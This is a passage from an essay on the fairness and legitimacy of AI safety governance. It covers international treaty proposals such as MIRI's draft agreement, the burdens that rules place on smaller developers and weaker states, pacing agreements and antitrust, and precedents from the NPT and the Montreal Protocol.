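The argument gives stronger support to a duty to assess the risks than to any particular limit. The Committee was writing about the environment, so applying its view to AI is an analogy. One of the precedents, *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), offers only limited support. The Committee considered dangers from rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead, but it found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. Lawyers also disagree about whether precaution obliges a state to act or only permits it to. Druzin and colleagues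 accept that the strictest version of precaution, in which developers would have to prove that their systems are safe, doesn't yet have enough international support.

Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis object that regulation would delay large and fairly certain benefits to prevent a speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues reply that these critics rely on Cass Sunstein's attack on the precautionary principle, although Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate how likely it is. This is a good reply for extinction risks, but not for lesser ones, where the lost benefits could easily exceed the harm.

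If the argument succeeds, it applies first to the stronger states. Most frontier developers work in the United States and China, and a catastrophe that began there could kill people anywhere. Both governments would probably resist the argument. The United States has long denied that the Covenant protects people outside its territory, and China has signed but never ratified it. A weaker state could still use the argument against a stronger one that demands safety from other countries while neglecting it at home. The argument doesn't oblige the weaker state to accept whatever terms the stronger one offers, since Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open.

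Some rules of international law bind states regardless of what they have agreed to. *The significance of state consent for the legitimate authority of customary international law* gives the bans on slavery and torture as examples, and notes that such rules rank above treaties. No AI safety rule has this status. States usually have to accept a rule very widely before it gains that status, so a government can't give it to a rule by declaring that the danger is serious.

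### Who may turn the duty into rules

States that accept the duty may still disagree about what it requires. One may want to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and another only those above 10²⁶, and neither number follows from the right to life. Somebody has to choose a single limit, because otherwise a company can move to whichever country has the looser one.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask when an international body has the right to set rules. They include in this right penalizing those who break the rules or rewarding those who follow them. Many people may be wrong about whether an institution has this right.

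On the traditional view, an institution may rule the states that have consented to it. Buchanan and Keohane think consent isn't enough. Weak states' consent is often not substantially voluntary, because strong states can make them much worse off if they refuse. Many governments also don't represent their people, so it is unclear why a ruler's consent should bind the citizens. In *The Legitimacy of the International Legal System*, Buchanan also argues that the consent of states can't make the international legal system as a whole legitimate, and he bases its legitimacy on justice instead.

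Suppose a military ruler signs an AI safety agreement to get chips, which he then uses to track his opponents. His signature is weak evidence of what the citizens want, but so would be his refusal, and those citizens would be among the victims of a catastrophe. Still, it would be dangerous to let stronger states ignore his refusal, because they could then dismiss any inconvenient refusal by calling the government unrepresentative. It seems safer to treat his refusal as a reason to look for independent evidence of what the citizens would gain or lose.

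Buchanan and Keohane replace simple consent with a more complicated standard. According to Karlsson Schaffer's critical paper, *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* (2010), an institution needs the ongoing consent of democratic states and must meet some substantive conditions, such as not violating basic human rights. Outsiders must also have enough information to judge how it behaves. Consent has to be ongoing because democratic governments must be able to change their minds after they join.

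The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives consent a larger role. His *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (2015) defends it against proposals to let a majority of states or people decide for everyone. But he thinks consent counts only if the parties negotiated under fair conditions. According to Simon Fraser University's summary of one of his lectures, *Fairness and Legitimacy in International Law-Making* (2013), he wanted to examine the charge that wealthy countries took unfair advantage of poor countries' vulnerability when they created the World Trade Organization. He accepts that his account is incomplete because it doesn't yet explain how to apply his principles to a real procedure for making treaties.

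Christiano describes his view as a "qualified requirement of voluntary agreement", which limits when states may refuse. In his work on climate change, he argues that states have a duty to cooperate on some urgent problems. A state that rejects a proposed agreement on such a problem therefore needs a good reason. Being asked to bear an unfair share of the burden would presumably qualify, but wanting to benefit from everyone else's restraint would not.

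Christiano resists global democracy partly because he thinks a legitimate democracy requires everyone it binds to have roughly equal stakes in its decisions, and people in different countries do not (Álvarez 2016). They may have equal stakes in preventing extinction, since everyone would die, but their stakes in the measures used to prevent it would still differ a great deal. A limit on large training runs would cost California billions of dollars and might cost Malawi very little for now.

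A body may also earn some authority by doing necessary work well. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues against Christiano that international institutions can have some legitimacy on these grounds, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a free and fair agreement. This argument suits an emergency, but it requires evidence that the institution prevents the danger. An AI safety agency would have trouble providing that evidence, because a decade without a disaster could mean either that the agency had worked or that there had been little danger.

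Republican theorists (in the old tradition of thinking about freedom, not the American party) judge institutions by non-domination. The philosopher Philip Pettit applied this idea to states in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010). On this view, even a country that a powerful council has left alone so far isn't free unless it has some way to contest the council's decisions that the council's strongest members can't block.

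The principle of non-domination also counts against doing nothing. Without an international body, a few companies and governments can expose everyone else to a catastrophic risk without being accountable to them. A country that rejects an imperfect council to protect its independence may still be subject to the decisions of a foreign laboratory.

### A draft agreement governed by two states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, wrote the most detailed proposal to which these theories apply, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. This draft treaty, whose Executive Council would be American and Chinese, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a little less than it took to train some strong models in 2025.

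Other members would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. These members would also have to ban research that makes AI more capable, and American and Chinese officials could interview their researchers.

MIRI would restrict research because better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, which is less than half the level at which monitoring would begin. A limit on training alone would therefore protect people less each year, and a country with few chips but good researchers could help undermine it.

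Besides speed, MIRI has practical reasons for the two-member Council. No agreement could work without both countries, and each would want to verify the other's conduct itself because they don't trust each other enough to rely on an outside inspector.

Another draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, shows that the same ban could be governed differently. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The amendment rules in the table come from *Article XIV* on that website.

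| Question | MIRI's agreement | Draft on the book's website |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs? | The United States and China, which may admit others to the Council | A council of the UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states, with a conference in which every party has one vote |
| Who approves a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations? | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both agree | The treaty's own agency; no answer within 30 days counts as approval unless the agency asks for more time |
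| Who can order an inspection of a suspected site? | The Council, if every member agrees | A majority of the council |
| Who pays? | Members of the Council | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's |
| Who can amend the main text? | The Council, if every member agrees | All parties must accept, though an amendment that the council recommends passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days |

MIRI's version is better for poor countries in that the United States and China would pay the regular budget, but in most other respects it protects weaker parties less. They could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council could ignore their suggestions. A state that joined would in effect consent in advance to whatever Washington and Beijing later agreed on.

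The rivalry between the two would give other countries some protection, because each could veto a change that favoured the other. MIRI values these vetoes because they make the limits hard to relax under short-term pressure. But they protect other countries only while the two disagree, and both might be willing to tighten the rules for everyone else's data centres.

The need for speed doesn't justify this amendment rule. Both drafts already let the head of the technical body make an immediate thirty-day change to a training threshold when delay would be dangerous. That leaves time to consult other members before a permanent change.

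MIRI's draft faces problems under each of the theories, some more serious than others. Members could leave, but only after giving a year's notice and either surrendering their larger chip clusters or making them permanently inoperable. A democracy that stays to keep those clusters hardly shows the ongoing consent that Buchanan and Keohane require. The negotiations would also fail Christiano's test if other states had to accept a finished text or lose their supply of chips. The main defect on the republican test is that weaker members could bring disputes only to the Council itself.

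The best defence of MIRI's agreement is an argument like Lefkowitz's. If the agreement would prevent extinction, and no fairer one were available in time, even a country with no vote would have strong reason to comply. But this argument depends on a high estimate of the danger, which many experts don't share, and on the claim that the two powers would refuse any fairer version. MIRI leaves membership of the Council to negotiation, so it doesn't claim that the Council could work only with two members.

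Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China doesn't accept it as a state. MIRI suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and allow inspections without becoming an ordinary party, as it has done with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. A forum post, *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?*, raises the wider worry that powerful countries may overlook each other's treatment of weaker ones to keep cooperating on AI. Taiwan has more leverage over chips than nearly any member of the agreement would have, but it could still end up following rules written by a Council that includes China, the government most hostile to it.

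### What the agreement could demand of countries that stay out

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not bind a non-member state unless that state consents. Members may still refuse to sell chips to non-members, and MIRI's draft treaty would require them to refuse. The draft also provides for "Protective Actions" against anyone, member or not, who is about to build superintelligence. These start with sanctions and could escalate to cyberattacks or air strikes on data centres.

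MIRI argues in a separate post that an agreement can't ignore outsiders, because a single dangerous project anywhere could undo everyone else's caution. Researchers might move to countries without a ban, and companies there could undercut competitors that pay for safety. MIRI proposes that members offer outsiders access to their computing power for beneficial uses, give poorer countries technical help, and pay part of their costs. Countries that still refused could face import bans on their AI services and other trade restrictions.

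The duty not to endanger others justifies some of these measures but not all of them. Suppose a country has no large data centres and mainly uses AI models it downloaded years ago. It refuses to join because it doesn't want American and Chinese officials questioning its researchers. Members could reasonably refuse to sell it thousands of chips that nobody would monitor. But a ban on its harmless translation software would punish it merely for staying out. MIRI could reply that the country's companies have an unfair advantage if they avoid safety costs, but that would justify at most a charge equal to those costs.

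Force raises a more serious problem. MIRI's draft describes Protective Actions as self-defence and would have members agree not to treat them as aggression. That promise couldn't bind a country that hasn't joined, which would keep its ordinary right not to be attacked. The draft does not threaten countries merely for refusing to sign, since members that built superintelligence would face the same actions. But if a powerful member used the prospect of air strikes to pressure countries into signing, their signatures would probably be void under Article 52.

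### The dispute over whose risks count

A safety duty can't settle much until people agree on what counts as unsafe. The safety session at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, was mostly about making national rules compatible. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) objects that this focus assumes countries already agree on what safety is. She works at the policy research organisation Research ICT Africa and helps develop Kenya's AI policy.

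Orembo distinguishes *model risks*, which come from what a system can do, such as help someone build a biological weapon, from *deployment risks*, which depend on where and how people use it. Examples of deployment risks are a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers and a welfare system that leaves people no way to appeal. She accepts that model risks deserve attention, but thinks international testing concentrates on them and misses much of the harm that Africans already experience.

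Her most striking evidence comes from the preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which described machine translations that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A model could pass every test for biological weapons and still make this mistake in an untested language.

Several delegates in Geneva made related complaints. According to Orembo, a Pakistani delegate said a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards, and a South African delegate demanded rules that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that when a few countries own most of the infrastructure, they also produce most of the evidence about its risks.

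One answer to this criticism is that catastrophic failures spread beyond the countries that worry about them most. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, had pointed out a month earlier that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. Countries with few spare hospital beds or weak cyber defences may suffer most. An African government therefore has its own reasons to care about model risks, even if it didn't help put them on the agenda.

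Ryan doesn't think this lets richer countries make the rules alone. He was criticising a proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation and share chips among trusted partners. Ryan argues that people who have to comply with rules should help shape them, and that inspectors need access wherever the risks are, including outside the coalition. He would give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards.

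Ryan's argument helps explain why weaker countries need a say, but not how much. Giving every country a veto over a test for biological weapons could leave everyone less safe. A country that will suffer from a danger may also not know how to measure it. The regional safety institute that Orembo proposes under the African Union would address this problem by letting African countries share scarce experts and produce their own evidence.

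The principle behind the safety duty also supports Orembo more than its usual advocates may expect. If nobody may impose grave risks on others, a company shouldn't sell a medical translation system for a language it has never tested the system in. Its duty to patients in Kenya doesn't depend on a contract with the Kenyan government. The two kinds of risk still call for different institutions. Kenya may need help to test a translation system, but it can ban a bad one within its borders. It can't protect itself in the same way from a pandemic that begins abroad.

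### Whether a state may demand what it does not do itself

Suppose a large state keeps training very powerful models but demands that a small one stop. The small state will probably call this hypocrisy, and reasonably so, but that doesn't cancel its own duty to stop, which it owes to everyone at risk. Similarly, someone who stores explosives in their flat endangers the whole building even if a neighbour does the same.

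Hypocrisy affects who may complain. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Casting the First Stone* (2006) that a person can lack the standing to condemn an act even if the condemnation is correct. On this view, the large state is in a poor position to blame or punish the small one, while a third country that trains no such models can object. The large state can still defend its people against an immediate danger, because they keep their claim to safety even when their government behaves badly.

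Some exemptions are justified. A high-security laboratory may study dangerous viruses and still insist that a school should not. A state that claims a similar exemption for AI has to show a relevant difference, such as much better security that outsiders can check, and having built the models first is not one.

An unjustified exemption can also make a safety duty much less effective. Suppose the large state's projects carry a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and the small state's carry an independent 1 per cent chance. The combined risk is 10.9 per cent. If only the small state stops, the risk falls to 10 per cent, and if both stop, it falls to zero. The small state should still stop, because a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone is far too high. But it has a good case for refusing additional burdens, such as paying for a monitoring system, until the large state accepts them too.

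MIRI's draft does better on this test than one might expect from its two-member Council. The United States and China would obey the same training limit as everyone else and give up much larger projects. Each would need the other's inspectors to approve its training runs above the monitoring threshold. The exception is that other countries would have to open a suspected secret site within 24 hours if the Council called for it, while the United States and China could each veto such an inspection on their own territory. If the two secretly agreed to break the limit, no other member could order an inspection of either.

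## Smaller AI developers and rules shaped by larger ones

A smaller developer may have to meet a safety obligation because a legislature passed a law, larger companies agreed on a standard, or a supplier wrote the duty into a contract. Larger companies can influence all three, but the smaller developer's agreement matters much more in some cases than in others.

| Source of the obligation | Does it bind a developer that never agreed? | Most likely unfairness |
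|---|---|---|
| Law | Yes, if the developer does business there | Costs that are too high for the risk a small company creates |
| Industry commitment | No, unless a law or a contract adopts it | Competitors wrote the standard |
| Supplier's contract | No, but refusing may mean losing a model, chips or cloud service | Terms that protect the supplier's business and do little for safety |

A law can be valid even if lobbyists helped to write it, so it is more useful to ask whether the law is legitimate. For it to be legitimate, legislators should have heard from smaller companies as well as large ones, and a company should be able to challenge a regulator's decision in court. This standard is harder to meet for foreign companies. A Kenyan start-up that sells software in the European Union has no vote there and probably no lobbyist, although it can leave that market.

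### Which developers the laws cover

The EU's AI Act doesn't exempt model developers with low revenue. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that the Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test it for serious risks, secure it and report incidents. The European Commission uses a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy.

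Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code in 2024 and 2025 with comments from about a thousand participants, but the companies that build general-purpose AI models also met the drafters in separate workshops. Mistral and Cohere signed the code, while Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way, which is probably harder for a company with few legal staff.

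American states have mostly used revenue to separate large developers from small ones.

| Law | Developers with the heaviest duties | Position of smaller developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those with a model above 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue | Lighter duties for other general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones |
| California's SB 53 | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Some reporting duties if they train a model above 10²⁶ operations |
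| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Those above $500 million in revenue, as in California | Exempt from the main duties |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Those above $500 million in revenue, which need annual audits from 2028 | No annual audit |

A company like Mistral could therefore face the EU's heaviest duties for a model that California's law doesn't cover.

Thresholds matter because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose an audit and the staff to prepare for it cost $2 million a year. For a company with $20 million in revenue, that is 10 per cent of revenue and could easily be its whole profit. For a company with $500 million in revenue, it is 0.4 per cent. A company just below the threshold has little reason to stay there, since it would have to turn away customers to save such a small share of its revenue.

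Delay can cost a small company even more. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that a licensing agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". A start-up with enough money for twelve months would use up a quarter of it during a three-month wait. A large company can sell its existing models while it waits.

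However, a company's revenue is a poor measure of the danger it creates. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, raised $2 billion in 2025 before it had released a product. Such a company could afford a very large training run and an audit. Much smaller companies can also do harm by changing a model someone else trained. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant, and one this cheap falls far below the threshold.

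These examples support exempting small companies from expensive procedures, but not from the duty to avoid imposing grave risks on other people. A legislature could put that duty on everyone and require annual audits only of companies that can afford them or whose models have shown dangerous capabilities.

### What the White House accord asks of outsiders

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the one-page text calls on developers to monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. It also calls for an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator to check that these controls work, and for an independent board committee to oversee all this.

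The accord isn't legally enforceable. President Trump called it "morally binding", but even a moral promise binds only those who made it. The accord therefore places no obligation on developers that didn't sign it, including Microsoft, whose chief executive attended the meeting.

The accord may still affect developers outside it. The text says governments could later turn these measures into law. A hospital buying AI software, or an insurer covering it, could start asking whether the developer meets the accord's standards. In a lawsuit over an accident, an American court may treat common industry practice as evidence of what a careful company would have done, although it doesn't have to follow that practice. A start-up whose board is two founders and an investor would then struggle to explain why it has no independent committee.

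The details still to be settled could matter more to smaller developers than the accord itself. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and that the participating companies will meet regularly to set standards. If those companies choose a test that needs a thousand advanced chips, they will raise the cost of entering the market, even if they don't mean to. They could avoid this by publishing drafts, inviting comments and accepting cheaper tests that give equally good evidence.

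An earlier White House framework caused more resentment because smaller companies couldn't read it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that leading companies accepted the framework at an August meeting and that the administration didn't plan to publish it. Under the framework, developers may voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but a source told Nolan that it defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk".

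The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nolan found disagreement about who benefits from this. Avoiding a review may help companies that publish such models catch up. But customers may prefer models that look "government-approved", and some companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit their models.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) judges the legitimacy of AI governance partly by whether the people subject to a decision get public reasons they could reasonably accept. A secret framework can hardly meet that standard. There may be good reasons to classify a test for biological weapons, but keeping secret which companies the rules cover is much harder to justify.

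### Whether slowing down together protects the leaders

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that leading AI companies slow the rate at which they improve their models, to give safety work time to catch up. His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
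- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that pacing could give the leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed this, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

Whether an agreement would lock in the leaders' advantage depends on whose progress it limits. Suppose the leaders' models score 100 on some measure of capability and a smaller developer's score 60. Without an agreement, the leaders improve by 30 points a year and the smaller developer by 20.

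| Arrangement | Leaders after four years | Smaller developer after four years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 220 | 140 | 80 |
| Everyone may improve by at most 10 points a year | 140 | 100 | 40 |
| Only the leaders are held to 10 points a year | 140 | 140 | 0 |

If the same limit applies to everyone, the smaller developer stays 40 points behind. It could reasonably complain that the leaders reached 100 without a limit and then imposed one on those still catching up. But the gap would have grown to 80 if nobody had slowed down. The leaders might well pull away like this because, according to Amodei, AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, and the companies with the best systems presumably gain most from that.

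Amodei prefers a version closer to the last row. In a post on X preserved by The Code/X Archive, he wrote that pacing should slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". Under this version the smaller developer can catch up, but the limit will then apply to it too, so it can't use a better idea to overtake quickly. The leaders also keep their customers, chips and income during the four years, so their commercial lead may outlast their technical one.

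In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that fully automate their own improvement, and pacing. Amodei also acknowledged that a company can raise safety standards elsewhere more effectively if it is ahead. This may be a sincere reason for wanting to lead, but it means his safety strategy and his company's commercial interest both favour staying ahead. A body without a stake in the result should therefore decide where the frontier is and who has reached it.

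Some employees of smaller developers also want the option to slow down. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. One of them was John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, though his signature doesn't show what his company would accept.

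### What competition law allows

American competition law may prevent companies from making such an agreement on their own. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, under what is called the *rule of reason*. But they treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, without considering the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements between competitors to limit output are usually illegal *per se*, and that a joint pause closely resembles one.

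Safety concerns may not justify an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

The legal risk of pausing work depends on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they sign a contract to pause together, the risk is high. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's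 failed test would still stop another's work. Felstead notes that the features that make a pause reliable, such as verification and penalties for leaving, also help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover pacing agreements. It distinguishes agreeing to slow down together from agreeing to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it may not slow anyone down.

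*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Anthropic wanted regulators to issue guidance on which kinds of safety coordination are permissible. Amodei's September essay went further and mentioned waivers of antitrust restrictions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Nearly all the experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption from Congress, but most thought guidance from the competition agencies would be useful. One noted that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that reduce competition.

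The effect of an agreement on smaller developers depends on what the leaders agree to do. If the leaders only slow themselves down, their customers may be worse off, but a smaller rival could gain some of those customers. If they also agree to deny chips, models or cloud services to companies that won't follow their standard, the smaller rival is the target. That possibility is worth watching because Nvidia, which sells most of the advanced chips, signed the White House accord, although neither newspaper account of the accord mentions any such term.

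A law avoids most of these difficulties. Felstead argues that if a statute required every developer to stop at a certain danger level, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. A statute would also let smaller developers argue their case to legislators, and it could include an exemption they can read.

### When a supplier sets the terms

A developer that builds on another company's model usually accepts standard terms, which may forbid certain uses and let the supplier monitor requests, change the rules or end the service. The contract is normally valid unless there was something like economic duress.

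Contract law gives companies less protection from unfair terms than it gives consumers. EU law on unfair contract terms, for example, protects people acting outside their trade, and American courts rarely find a contract between businesses unconscionable. The usual reasons are that companies can get legal advice, compare suppliers and raise their prices to cover a risk. They also benefit from knowing that courts will enforce what they sign. These reasons are weak when the company has five employees and faces a supplier that won't change a word. Australia extends its rules on unfair standard terms to businesses with fewer than 100 employees or less than A$10 million in turnover, which seems a sensible response.

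An AI supplier can choose to stop serving a developer that relies on its models. For example, Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, relied partly on OpenAI's models. After SpaceX, whose AI business competes with OpenAI, bought Cursor, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI linked its decision to the change of owner and didn't make access depend on a safety condition, such as a new test or security measure.

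Cursor had eleven weeks' notice, other suppliers and a rich new owner. A start-up with one supplier and enough money for three months would be much worse off. If that supplier said "accept these inspections or lose access in eleven weeks", the start-up would probably sign without reading closely, even though the supplier was entitled to end the contract.

The terms can still be unfair. Suppose the start-up sells a program that writes up doctors' notes. Its supplier requires it to block requests for help with making pathogens and to report repeated attempts. The supplier also requires copies of the doctors' notes, which it may use to develop a competing program. Another supplier with the same safety concerns would probably also require the blocking and the reports, but it could attract the start-up by not asking for the notes. The first two duties are therefore easy to defend, but the supplier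 is using safety as an excuse for the third, which gives it something valuable.

Competition law may help a smaller developer if its supplier is dominant. German and French law also restrict a company's abuse of another firm's economic dependence on it, even if the company doesn't dominate the whole market. American law offers less protection and usually lets a company choose its customers.

A start-up gets more practical protection by running its own copy of an open-weight model, but if it rents the machines, it depends on a cloud company instead. The start-up also becomes responsible for safeguards that the supplier used to run.

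### Whether safety rules protect established companies

Critics often say that large AI companies support safety rules to keep out competitors. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, makes this charge about pacing. It argues that burdens established companies can easily carry will be too heavy for new ones, and that open-source models may be the most serious long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

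The article also says that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, ten times the revenue of a company that earns $20 million a year. Evaluators of a smaller company would presumably cost far less, but nobody yet knows how much less. The article adds that METR, which evaluates AI models and which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has funding and family ties to people at Anthropic. A smaller developer has good reason to refuse any evaluator with links to a competitor, because the evaluator would see the developer's trade secrets.

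Calling the plan a cartel is less convincing. A cartel that slows down will lose customers to faster outsiders unless it can restrain newcomers, and voluntary pacing gives it no way to do that. The charge therefore depends on the legislation that Amodei also wants, especially on whom it would cover.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has tried to put the burden on leading developers. In his post on X, he said SB 53, which Anthropic supported, completely exempts companies below $500 million. He also said Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047, an earlier California bill, and had asked for more rigorous tests of the most advanced models than of others. The exemption in SB 53 is slightly narrower than he claimed, because a smaller company that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations still has to publish some information and report serious incidents. His main point still holds, because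 very few small companies can afford to train such a model.

The history of SB 1047 also does not fit the charge well. The bill would have required safety plans and audits for very expensive models and exposed their developers to lawsuits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024, although they were among the companies best able to afford compliance. Elon Musk supported it while his company xAI was still a newcomer. But many start-ups and their investors opposed it. They feared that large companies would stop publishing models that start-ups could build on, which could hurt even start-ups the law didn't cover. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

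Large companies may simply prefer mild rules to strict ones, and one set of rules to many. If so, supporting SB 53 and opposing SB 1047 are both consistent with self-interest. But thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes a broad federal law that would override state rules, so Anthropic is apparently willing to accept several sets of rules. Smaller developers that aren't exempt would have to keep track of them all.

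Large companies' motives for supporting a rule don't show whether it is justified. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competition. The Baptists weren't wrong just because bootleggers profited. Likewise, an AI safety test may both prevent a disaster and benefit the company that proposed it.

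A smaller developer has a stronger objection if it can show that a cheaper rule would give nearly as much protection, or that larger companies with equally dangerous models are not bound by the rule. The evidence supports this objection more strongly against secret frameworks and suppliers' terms than against the American state laws, which spare most small companies their heaviest duties. The fears Nolan reports are mainly that customers and governments will treat a few companies' closed models as the only safe ones. Exempting small companies from audits does not address those fears, and a small company may even want an affordable test so that it can prove its model is safe too.

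## Writing terms that a weaker party can fairly accept

Negotiators can fix many of the defects described so far before anyone signs. Two older treaties are useful to compare because both gave strong and weak countries different duties, and the weak countries have been much happier with one than with the other.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while every other member promises never to acquire them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires all its members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but gives poorer countries more time and pays their extra costs.

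The Montreal Protocol was easier for countries to accept than a treaty renouncing nuclear weapons, because a country gives up much less by changing its refrigerators. But the drafting also explains some of the difference.

### Who owes what

The NPT allows a member state to keep nuclear weapons only if it exploded one before 1 January 1967, as the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had done. Other members can never join this privileged group.

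India refused to sign the treaty. China had beaten it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, and the treaty would have let China keep its bomb while requiring India to renounce one. In 1965 the UN General Assembly had called for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and India argued that the treaty didn't provide one. It tested its own device in 1974. India may have wanted a bomb regardless of the treaty's terms, but its objection had merit, because a country's weapons are no safer for having been built before other countries' weapons.

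The best defence of the date is that five nuclear powers are less dangerous than twenty-five. A country without nuclear weapons also gains a lot if its neighbours promise not to build them, which helps explain why nearly every state joined.

The Montreal Protocol instead gave countries different deadlines for reaching the same end point. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person a year could delay each step by ten years. After later amendments, rich countries had to stop producing and using CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, apart from a few essential uses.

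A delay can allow more harm before the obligations take effect. Under the Montreal Protocol, some developing countries used more CFCs during the grace period than before it. Drafters can limit such increases by capping use during the delay, as the Protocol did. The arrangement is failing if governments keep extending the delay or companies move production to the countries where it applies.

For AI, duties could also depend on what a system can do. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, proposes binding rules only for models that are trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and also show capabilities well beyond those of earlier models. The rules would apply equally to American, Chinese, European and open models. Most developing countries would have few duties at first and would take on the full set only if they built a dangerous model.

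A capability rule can work like the NPT's cutoff date if the stronger side also limits how far others may advance. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that American partnerships on data centres in the Gulf include safeguards to keep the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in AI compute. Such safeguards protect the American lead whether or not the partners' data centres are safe. A weaker party should ask what it would have to do to earn the same rights as the stronger one, because if nothing would be enough, the duty is about rank.

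### What the weaker party gets in return

The NPT's non-nuclear members received two promises. In Article IV, all parties agreed to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy. In Article VI, they agreed to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

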